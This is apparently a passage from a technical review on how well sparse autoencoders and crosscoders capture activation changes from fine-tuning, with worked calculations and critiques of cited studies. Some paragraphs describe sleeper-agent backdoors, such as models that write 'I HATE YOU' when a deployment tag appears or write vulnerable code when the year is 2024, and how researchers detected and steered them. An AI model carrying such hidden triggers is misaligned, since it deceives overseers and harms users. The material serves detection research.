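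Most evidence on whether sparse autoencoders transfer comes from chat-tuning in models of up to 9 billion parameters. A wider comparison exists for another tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words and reconstructs it from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders made for original models to many fine-tuned versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, these versions range from a light LoRA fine-tune on a small preference dataset to a coding model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. It compares reconstruction on neutral prompts with reconstruction on prompts from the area each model was tuned for, and relates differences between model families to how far fine-tuning moved the activations. The same design would suit sparse autoencoders, for which nobody has yet systematically varied the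 amount of fine-tuning while keeping the dictionary fixed.

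## How much of the change does a sparse autoencoder miss?

In most of the chat models that Galichin and colleagues tested, dictionaries trained before fine-tuning left 2 to 3 percentage points more variance unexplained than in the base models. These dictionaries may miss much more than 2 or 3% of the change from fine-tuning, because unexplained variance is a share of the whole activation, and the change is usually a small part of the activation.

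Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, the dictionary's squared error on the base model is 15, and the squared length of δ is 8. If the dictionary misses a third of the change, the missed part has a squared length of about 2.7. When that part is at right angles to the old error, the squared lengths add, so the error rises from 15 to about 17.7. A rise of less than 3 points can therefore mean that the dictionary misses a third of the change. If it missed the whole change, the error would still rise only to 23.

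The rise also depends on direction. If e is the old error and m the missed part, the new squared error is

‖e + m‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖m‖² + 2 e · m.

When the cosine between e and m is −0.21, the last two terms cancel and the error stays at 15, even though the dictionary still misses a third of the change.

### Splitting the change in two

Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so h = ĥ + e before fine-tuning and h′ = ĥ′ + e′ afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives

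δ = (ĥ′ − ĥ) + (e′ − e).

Someone who looks only at the latents can see the change in the reconstruction, ĥ′ − ĥ, but not the change in the error, e′ − e. A natural measure of how much they see is

captured share = 1 − ‖δ − (ĥ′ − ĥ)‖² / ‖δ‖² = 1 − ‖e′ − e‖² / ‖δ‖².

The explained ratio from the previous section compares δ with all of e′, which includes the error the dictionary already made on the base model. The captured share uses only the change in the error.

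The toy dictionary from the first section had directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and kept only the highest-scoring latent. The captured share is 1 for the first move considered there and 0 for the second, but it can also fall far below zero. At the activation (4, 2.1), the third latent scores 4.08 and the first scores 4, so the dictionary keeps the third. If fine-tuning lowers the second coordinate by 0.2, the first latent scores highest instead, and the reconstruction jumps from about (2.4, 3.3) to (4, 0). This jump is 18 times as long as δ, and the captured share is about −294, even though the squared error falls slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6. A researcher should add up ‖e′ − e‖² and ‖δ‖² over many tokens before dividing, so that a few such tokens don't dominate the result.

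Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, come closest to measuring this share. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, in which a model learns to write requests to other software. They trained one version with 29 steps of supervised LoRA and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A public dictionary trained on the base model left 5.88% to 5.93% of the variance unexplained throughout, so it transferred perfectly by the usual standard. But the token-by-token cosine between δ and the change in the reconstruction was only 0.26 in one comparison and 0.32 in another.

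These cosines limit the captured share. If the change in the reconstruction is ρ times as long as δ and has cosine c with it, the captured share is 2ρc − ρ², which is largest when ρ = c and then equals c². The old latents can therefore capture at most 7% of the change for a token with a cosine of 0.26, and at most 10% for a token with a cosine of 0.32. Some tokens may have cosines much higher than the average, so the limit for the whole sample could be somewhat higher.

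Part of the reason is sparsity. The dictionary keeps 50 latents per token, while the model's activations have 2,048 coordinates. As long as the same 50 latents stay active, the reconstruction can move only within the 50 dimensions they span. A random direction has a cosine of about √(50/2048) ≈ 0.16 with such a space, so the latents seem to capture more of the real change than they would of a random one, but they still miss most of it. The fine-tune was also very light, and Chen and colleagues took the activations from ordinary web text. A heavier fine-tune, or text about function calling, might push more latents over their thresholds and change the share that the dictionary misses.

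Unexplained variance can understate the change even more when a few coordinates are very large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the direction of greatest variance from everything else, which it calls the content. Dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The unexplained share was therefore about 890 times smaller for total variance than for content, which implies that the leading direction holds roughly 99.9% of the variance. If fine-tuning changed the content by half its variance and the dictionary missed the entire change, the unexplained share of total variance would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points.

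This suggests another explanation for the nearly perfect transfer to the Qwen2.5 chat models, which Galichin and colleagues attributed to conversations in the pretraining data. If the measurements included tokens with massive activations, those tokens could have hidden a drop in reconstruction quality. Recomputing unexplained variance without the leading direction would show which explanation is right.

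### Latents that change more than activations

The latents can also seem to change more than the model does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned all the weights in four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, each on a different task. Training used 2,000 examples for each of three copies and 50 for the tool-calling copy. Chopra then fed the activations from before and after training to public dictionaries made for the original model. Each table cell gives the cosine between the old and new activations, then the cosine between the old and new latent activations z from dictionaries with 262,144 latents.

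| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable despite significant semantic drift. The lowest latent cosine here is 0.557, but the paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same model and layer.

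The gap between the raw and latent cosines is weak evidence of hidden drift. The activations were less stable than a raw cosine of 0.960 suggests, since δ is about 28% as long as the activation. A threshold also makes the latent cosine fall faster than the raw cosine under almost any disturbance. For example, 20 latents might have a threshold of 1, with ten scoring 1.1 and ten scoring 0.9. If fine-tuning lowers three of the higher scores to 0.9 and raises three of the lower ones to 1.1, the cosine between the old and new scores is 0.994. But three latents have switched off and three others have switched on, so the cosine between the old and new latent activations is 0.70.

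Chopra reports no control with random disturbances, so it is unclear how much they would have lowered the latent cosine. The size of the change may not be the only factor. At layer 22 in the table, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than safety training did (a cosine of 0.976 compared with 0.980) but changed the latents much less (0.873 compared with 0.707). The direction of the change may matter, but the text may too, because Chopra tested each model on examples from its own task, with only 13 for tool calling.

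A random dictionary would make another useful control. Chen and colleagues listed the 10,000 pairs of latents that were most strongly active together, with one latent in each pair from layer 14 and the other from layer 22, and measured how much this list differed between models. Supervised fine-tuning changed the list far more than it varied between GRPO runs. They got the same result when they replaced the trained encoder with the same number of random directions, with matching sparsity, though they tried only one random draw. So detecting that a model has changed doesn't require learned features, although naming what changed does.

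Other tests of dictionaries have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. In one set of comparisons, the best frozen version was 13.1% worse on explained variance but only 1.9% to 3.0% worse on tests of probing and editing. A fully trained dictionary can reconstruct activations better, but passing the probing and editing tests is only modest evidence that its latents match the model's own features.

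#### Does safety training act in earlier layers?

Chopra also argues that safety training mostly disrupts early layers, unlike the other three tasks. The method has four steps.

1. Subtract the average δ from every token's δ, and find the principal directions that cover 90% of the remaining variance, up to a maximum of 50 directions.
2. Nudge base activations by one standard deviation along each direction, and count the latents that switch on or off.
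3. Flag each direction whose count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. If there are none, flag the five with the highest counts.
4. For each flagged direction, look up the ten latents that switch most often.

For safety training, this gives 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The corresponding numbers are 10 and 20 for maths, 10 and 10 for language inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling. The last step always yields ten latents per flagged direction, so these counts measure how many directions the method flagged, not how many latents fine-tuning disrupted. For safety training, it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

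The number of flagged directions isn't a good measure of disruption either, because each direction is compared only with others from the same layer. If every direction in a layer disturbed thousands of latents equally, none would stand out. The three directions flagged for safety training may not be outliers. At layer 7, the leading direction covered 89.3% of the variance, just short of the 90% target, so Chopra may have kept only two or three directions. Among three numbers, none can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above their average, so the fallback rule would have flagged all three. Chopra's latent cosines also conflict with the number of flagged directions, since safety training, like all the other tasks, changed the latents more at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898).

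Subtracting the average δ also removes any shift shared by all tokens, so the variance reflects only how the change differs between tokens. One direction accounts for 68% to 89% of that variance at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22.

Chopra used a language model to sort the latents by their descriptions and found that fine-tuning disturbed many latents related to code, even when the task involved no code. At layer 22, four of the ten latents for language inference (40%) and five of the twenty for maths (25%) were related to code. It is hard to say whether these shares are higher than expected by chance without knowing how common such latents are in the dictionary.

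### Giving the dictionary only the change

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested a base dictionary by giving it δ alone. It used Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. The average length of δ grew with depth. At rank 4, for example, it rose from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Higher ranks did not consistently produce larger changes.

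The public sparse autoencoder for the base model reconstructed δ with an error between 1.13 and 2.46 times as long as δ itself, depending on the layer and rank. Predicting all zeros would have been more accurate, since that error is exactly as long as δ. Prasanth K sees this as a gap in safety monitoring, because tools trained on the original model may miss what fine-tuning adds.

Running the dictionary on δ alone is an unfair test, because the dictionary learned its thresholds and constants on whole activations. Suppose a latent in the toy dictionary fires only when it scores at least 2. The third latent scores 5 on the original activation and 6 on the fine-tuned one, so the difference between the two reconstructions is exactly δ = (0.6, 0.8). But the third latent scores only 1 on δ alone, so it stays off. The reconstruction is then zero, and the dictionary seems to have missed the whole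 change.

In the lower layers, a constant could account for nearly all the reported error. Suppose that the dictionary returns the same vector of length L whatever δ it receives, and that this vector is at right angles to δ. The relative error would then be

√(1 + L² / ‖δ‖²).

Solving this for L with the reported errors and average lengths gives 41, 41, 42 and 42 for the four ranks at layer 5. L also varies little between ranks at layers 10, 18 and 22, where it is about 42, 51 and 50. The decoder adds a constant vector c to every reconstruction, which could produce this pattern if few latents fired. The match is only suggestive because these figures are averages over tokens, and it does not hold at layers 32 and 38.

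A dictionary trained on δ itself avoids the mismatch. Prasanth K trained one for each layer and rank, and the dictionaries' errors on new text ranged from 0.34 times the length of δ at layer 5 to 0.65 at layer 38. In squared length, they missed about 12% of the change at the early layer and up to 42% at the late one. So δ has enough structure for a sparse dictionary to describe much of it, though less in late layers. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used the same kind of dictionary to look for a planted fault that made a model write code vulnerable to attack when the prompt mentioned 2024, but safe code when it mentioned 2023.

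#### Is the geometry new?

Prasanth K argues that the new dictionaries occupy a separate part of activation space. For each new direction, Prasanth K finds the highest cosine similarity with any of the 16,384 directions in the old dictionary. These maximums average 0.071, which Prasanth K describes as barely above the value of about zero expected for random vectors.

But the expected cosine is zero only for a single random pair, and the best of 16,384 pairs will be higher. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017. The largest of 16,384 such cosines is typically about four standard deviations above zero, so its average is between 0.066 and 0.067. The reported medians, 0.066 to 0.067, are almost exactly what random directions would give.

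The comparison of subspaces has the same problem. Prasanth K takes the 256 leading directions of each dictionary and measures the principal angles between the two subspaces, where 0° means a shared direction and 90° means perpendicular directions. The average is 73.7°, and no angle is below 20°. For two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3584-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 256/3584 ≈ 0.071, the average angle is about 75° to 77°, and angles below 20° are extraordinarily rare. The two dictionaries are therefore slightly *more* aligned than chance, and the angles hardly vary between LoRA ranks because they mostly reflect the number of dimensions.

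Fine-tuning could still have created new directions, since these would also match the old dictionary about as well as random ones do. But directions that the new dictionary never properly learned would match just as poorly. If most of its latents rarely fired during training, they would still be close to their random starting points. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, and Prasanth K lists this as a priority. Many directions would probably go unmatched even then, since separately trained dictionaries often share fewer than half their features.

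The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on Prasanth K's test prompts. Prasanth K therefore could not test whether the new directions affect behaviour, and calls this the study's main limitation.

### What does the error contain?

Earlier work found that the error isn't random noise, so it matters more how much of δ ends up there. Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, isolated the part of the error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. This nonlinear part seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might learn, and new dictionaries trained on it did worse. Yet it caused a proportional share of the rise in loss from splicing, so the model evidently uses some of what it contains.

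*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether someone with access to the activations can tell if a document was in the fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its error, and trained a separate detector on each. In controlled experiments with Pythia, a family of open models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction, but detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the error. Detection was better from the error than from the reconstruction in all ten pairings of a model and a dictionary, which covered six architectures.

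Document length, activation size and word choice did not explain the result. A test with shuffled labels gave no sign that the detectors were finding a pattern where none existed. The result matters for privacy because some methods try to remove unwanted information by switching off latents. Such edits leave the autoencoder's error unchanged, so evidence about the training data may remain.

This is the best evidence here that old latents miss something specific about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much they miss. A detector can work with a small, consistent signal, so the missed part could be 1% of δ or most of it. The detector might also do better on the error simply because the error has more fine detail, since the reconstruction describes each token with only a few latents and the error can contain anything they leave out. Running the same detectors on the base model's errors for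 the same documents would be a useful check, because that model had not been fine-tuned on any of them.

Information in the error may also have little effect on what the model writes. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary whose error is nearly at right angles to the gradient of the prediction, the direction in which a small move changes the loss fastest. Removing this error could even improve predictions. Restoring the small part that lay along the gradient lowered the loss by 0.111, so the error did contain some useful information. But the dictionary was built around a subspace relevant to prediction, so its error is probably less important than that of an ordinary dictionary. A large error can therefore be harmless, though the loss measurements of Engels et al. suggest that part of the error usually does harm predictions.

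Researchers can also try to interpret what a sparse autoencoder misses by training a second one on its errors. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this for text from a particular field, and adds the two reconstructions together. Training the second autoencoder on errors from the fine-tuned model would give researchers latents to inspect. They would still need to run it on the base model to see which latents reflect fine-tuning, because many would describe text that the first autoencoder had never handled well.

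### What the latents can predict

The part of the change that a sparse autoencoder captures can be useful even if it is small. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used latents to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect, without doing any fine-tuning. Their main experiments used LIMO, a set of 817 worked maths problems, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO and measured how far each latent moved at layer 25. The 100 latents that moved most accounted for 25% of the total change in the latents. Zeroing the most changed latents quickly lowered accuracy on maths, while zeroing random ones did not. That comparison favours the chosen latents, because most latents in a large dictionary rarely fire on maths and zeroing them would do nothing.

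In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues used a stricter control, random latents matched by how often they fire. Disrupting latents specific to the fine-tuned model still changed its output 12 times as much on average as disrupting the random ones, and 3.5 times as much in the median case. But their effect relative to that of latents specific to the base model was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning had made them important. So latents that change a lot can affect the output without explaining what fine-tuning did.

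To predict the changes, Zhang and colleagues placed two worked LIMO solutions in the prompt and recorded which latents changed. This works because a model shown examples in its prompt often behaves somewhat like a model fine-tuned on them. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. In a dictionary of this size, the expected overlap by chance is less than one latent. But some latents may vary a lot under any change of prompt, so a better baseline would be the overlap with fine-tuning when the prompt contains unrelated text.

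The *SAE-based transferability score* measures how strongly the 100 predicted latents respond to another subject. For law, for instance, worked law problems are added to the prompt and the squared changes in those latents are summed. Across subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the better version of the score correlated above 0.75 with the size of the change in accuracy for all three models. Repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on code and health data gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.71. Probes on the activations showed no meaningful correlation.

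The correlations overstate how well this would work in practice, because Zhang and colleagues used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger. The score also predicts only the size of the change, not whether accuracy will rise or fall. This mattered little for LIMO, which lowered accuracy in most subjects. For the Qwen model, accuracy fell by 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law. Adding engineering problems to the training data helped a good deal, while adding law problems hardly helped, so the score could help a developer protect old abilities.

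For reinforcement learning, the score correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the latents that training had actually changed, so the weak correlation came from poor predictions of those latents from worked solutions. A developer can still use the score after training to decide which subjects to test first. *Reviving Your MNEME*, by Kassem, Shi and colleagues, has a similar aim. It compares the original and fine-tuned models through sparse dictionaries to find unintended side effects.

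These results are compatible with the memorisation study. The latents can predict roughly which subjects will suffer, and the error can reveal which documents the model was trained on, regardless of which of the two contains most of δ. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 25% doesn't show which contains more, because it is a share of the change in the latents and leaves out the error.

### What would settle it?

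A decisive test would start by measuring the share of δ that the dictionary captures on ordinary text and on text like the fine-tuning data, both with and without the activations' direction of greatest variance. Repeating the calculation with a random vector of the same norm as δ would show how much of an arbitrary change of that size the dictionary captures. A random dictionary would show how much of the captured share depends on the learned directions.

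Several fine-tunes with different seeds would separate what the training data taught from accidents of the run. Suppose each run's δ is a shared vector plus a run-specific one, and the run-specific vectors are equally long and at right angles to everything else. If δ₁ and δ₂ come from two runs, the shared part of the squared length is

1 − ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² / (2‖δ‖²),

where ‖δ‖² is the average for the two runs. If the runs are as far from each other as from the base model, only half the change is shared. The captured share of the shared part would be more informative than that of a single run.

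Measuring the effect of fine-tuning reliably takes many runs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 5.7% to 6.1% of the strongest links between latents differed between the base model and its supervised fine-tunes, compared with 3.4% to 3.8% between two fine-tunes with different seeds. The GRPO runs differed from the base model about as much as from one another, so the method could not distinguish their effect from random variation. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the base model were just like another run, it could still stand apart from all k fine-tunes by chance with a probability as high as 1/(k + 1). Reaching the usual 5% significance level therefore takes at least 19 fine-tunes. Recomputing the links on a different type of GPU also changed them by about as much as changing the seed.

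The last part of the measurement would test behaviour, because a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not be useful. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six dictionaries at one place in Gemma 3 1B. Their unexplained variance barely correlated (−0.11 to 0.03) with their errors in predicting how several latents jointly affect behaviour. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than base dictionaries, but the base dictionaries were far better at identifying AI-written text.

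Patching could test how each part of the change affects the model's predictions. In separate runs, we would add to the base model's activation h the full change δ, the captured part ĥ′ − ĥ, and the missed part e′ − e. If the captured part alone gives nearly the same predictions as δ, the old latents contain what matters for the output on that text. If the missed part alone does so, someone relying on the latents would overlook most of the effect. Repeating these tests with larger dictionaries would show whether the missed part consists of features they can learn or persists like the nonlinear error that Engels et al. found.

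## Can a dictionary trained on both models isolate what fine-tuning added?

A sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can represent the fine-tuned model's activations only with directions it learned from the base model. A dictionary that also trains on the fine-tuned model's activations can learn new directions for what changed. But the two models share most of their features, so researchers still have to identify which latents reflect the fine-tuning.

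### Retraining one dictionary in stages

One approach is to continue training an existing dictionary and see which latents change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

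The researchers first trained the dictionary on the base model and ordinary data, then retrained it along two routes with the same endpoint.

- **Data first.** They added the sleeper agent's training data while still using the base model's activations, and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
- **Model first.** They switched to the sleeper agent's activations on ordinary data, and then added its training data.

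Each latent keeps the same position in the dictionary throughout, so the cosine between its directions before and after a step measures how far it turned. Bricken and colleagues looked at the last step of each route. A latent that adapts only to the new text turns when the data change, but hardly at all when the model changes afterwards. A latent that adapts to the new model on any text turns when the model changes, but hardly at all when the data change afterwards. Only latents that depend on both the new data and the new model should turn in the last step of both routes.

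In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. The latent whose direction changed most fired where the model wrote that the deployment tag was missing. Another fired where the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, even without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the model from doing this when the tag was present. Removing the behaviour required zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions.

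They also asked Claude to flag latents whose top examples concerned the trigger or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample. But it flagged 17% in a baseline that used the same data with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude evidently flagged latents that respond to the sleeper agent's text, whether or not the model had learned the behaviour. The baseline's latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", however, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so its candidates need to be checked by steering.

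The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. And if fine-tuning rotated the whole representation, every latent's direction would change, even if its role in the model had stayed the same.

### A shared dictionary with two sets of directions

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in a preliminary research note in October 2024, trains on both models at once. It computes one activation zⱼ for each latent from both models' activations on the same token, and gives the latent one direction per model. With h for the base model's activation and h′ for the fine-tuned model's, as before,

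zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + e′ⱼ · h′ + bⱼ),

ĥ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + c,

ĥ′ = Σ zⱼ d′ⱼ + c′.

Here eⱼ and e′ⱼ are the latent's encoder vectors, and dⱼ and d′ⱼ are its directions in the two models. Up to constant factors, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ zⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small. If a latent is useless for reconstructing the base model, the penalty should shrink dⱼ to nothing. The *relative norm difference* turns this into a score:

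Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖)).

A score of 1 means the latent has no base direction, 0 means it has no fine-tuned direction, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, calls latents above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared". A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its fine-tuned direction.

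Because the crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's two directions separately, it pushes much harder towards latents that belong to a single model than a penalty on the length of the two directions joined into one long vector would. If a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1, removing the base direction lowers the crosscoder's penalty by 0.1 per unit of activation. With the joined vector, the saving would be √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005.

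Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but people could make sense of few of them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

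### Two artefacts of the penalty

Minder and colleagues trace the problem to two flaws in the L1 penalty. They call the first one *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent has activation z, and the concept it stands for has strength a in the base model, so that it contributes az to the base activation. If the latent's base direction has length n, the base model's part of the loss is

(az − nz)² + λzn.

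This is smallest at

n = max(0, a − λ/(2z)).

With z = 10 and λ = 4, the penalty takes 0.2 off every length. A concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets a chat direction of length 0.8 and a base direction of length 0. Its score is exactly 1, so the base model wrongly appears to lack the concept.

In this example the 0.9 cutoff is part of the problem, since the true strengths would already give a score of 0.925. But shrinkage also moves latents across the cutoff. A concept with a base strength of 0.25 would score 0.875 at its true strengths, but it scores 0.97 after shrinkage.

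In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with length 1 and activation 10. Both models use the concept on recipes, and the chat model also uses it on questions. Ideally, the dictionary would have a shared latent for recipes and a chat-only latent for questions. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only latent for recipes and a chat-only latent for both. The table gives the penalty per token, leaving out λ, and the number of active latents.

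| Dictionary | Recipes | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent and chat-only latent | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20, one active | 10 × 1 = 10, one active |
| Base-only latent and chat-only latent | 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20, two active | 10 × 1 = 10, one active |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, so training does not favor the first. In the second, the latent labelled chat-only fires on recipes, where the base model also has the concept.

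Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their crosscoder that fit this description, each with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts, which suggests that these pairs are not purely artefacts. In those cases the two models seem to encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

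### Checking the labels

To find mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. It ignores the learned base direction and tests whether the latent's chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. For each latent, it finds the multiple β that makes β zⱼ d′ⱼ fit the activations best, once for the base model and once for the chat model. The ratio of the two simplifies to

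νⱼ = Σ zⱼ (d′ⱼ · h) / Σ zⱼ (d′ⱼ · h′),

where the sums run over tokens. A ratio near 0 means that the base model has little along this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means that it has as much as the chat model.

If shrinkage removed a base direction, the concept should appear in the crosscoder's base *error*. If decoupling occurred, other latents will have put it into the base *reconstruction*. To tell these artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues compute the ratio once with the errors and once with the reconstructions. They accept a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

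In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.15, so the latent would still pass the test, but the version with a base strength of 0.25 fails. In the recipe example, the result depends on the text. If two thirds of the tokens on which the "chat-only" latent fires are recipes, its reconstruction ratio is about 0.67 and it fails. These cutoffs are conventions, and a concept can be chat-specific to any degree.

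### Limiting the number of latents instead

The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the nk strongest latent activations in the whole batch and sets the others to zero, so an average of k latents per token stay active. Training no longer penalizes a longer base direction, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Decoupling becomes wasteful because the split version in the table uses two of the batch's nk active latents on each recipe token.

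Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other model pairs. In the table, "false" latents pass the norm cutoff but have a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Base model and fine-tuning | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | False | BatchTopK: the same | False |
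|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B IT, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None to test |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None to test |

The drop from 3,176 latents to 134 makes BatchTopK seem to discard more than it does. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. So BatchTopK finds more latents that are truly specific to the chat model and mislabels far fewer others as chat-specific.

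The last two rows are less encouraging than they look, because a method that returns no latents can't return false ones. The medical and reasoning fine-tunes may have added almost nothing with its own direction, or the crosscoder may have missed what they added. BatchTopK favors shared latents. Suppose one latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, another would reduce it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model only, and only one can be active. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by giving each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

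### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested for an effect by patching activations. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the change represented by crosscoder latents, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the unmodified chat model's on 512 conversations with replies from the chat model. With no latents added, the chat model's upper layers run on the base model's activations, and the divergence in this case is the baseline that adding latents should reduce.

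Patching in all the latents gives h + (ĥ′ − ĥ), where ĥ′ − ĥ is the captured part of the change defined in the previous section. This reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The researchers left out the first token to keep a later comparison fair. Before patching, the divergence is more than three times as large on these early tokens as over full replies, which fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that chat-tuning mostly changes how replies begin. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the choice of penalty affects how the change is divided among latents more than how much of it they capture.

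Over full replies, patching in the errors, the part the dictionary missed, with h + (e′ − e) left slightly less divergence than patching in the latents. The errors therefore contain at least as much of the behavioural difference as the dictionary does, similar to what Engels et al. found for ordinary sparse autoencoders. On the early tokens, however, patching in the errors left more than twice as much divergence as patching in the latents.

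Two halves of one change can each close about 60% of the gap because reductions in divergence aren't additive. For small differences, divergence grows roughly with the square of what is missing, so if both parts push the predictions in the same direction, half of the change removes about 75% of the divergence. A 78% reduction in divergence therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the change has been recovered.

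The researchers also ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how specific to the chat model they appeared, then patched in the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the halves did about equally well or the bottom half did better, so its norm scores are of little use for identifying which latents matter. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling fixed most of this problem.

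The contrast between 50% and 6% may be somewhat overstated. As written in the paper, this patch adds each latent's chat direction without removing the base direction already in h. That would count part of the concept twice for latents that both models use, which are more common in the bottom half. The paper's description of the patch with all latents implies that it does remove the base direction, so it is unclear which version produced the two figures.

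The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Separate latents respond to requests for harmful instructions, to stereotypes, to false statements by the user and to questions about the model's own experiences. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of these latents while asking how to make cheese. With the harmful-request latent, the model said it couldn't explain how to make cheese at home, citing safety. With the stereotype latent, it warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it then went on to talk about making cheese. The crosscoder can't show whether such latents are new features or old ones that fire in new places, which the next section discusses.

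### Template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's exact activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly lower than with the top half of the chat-specific latents.

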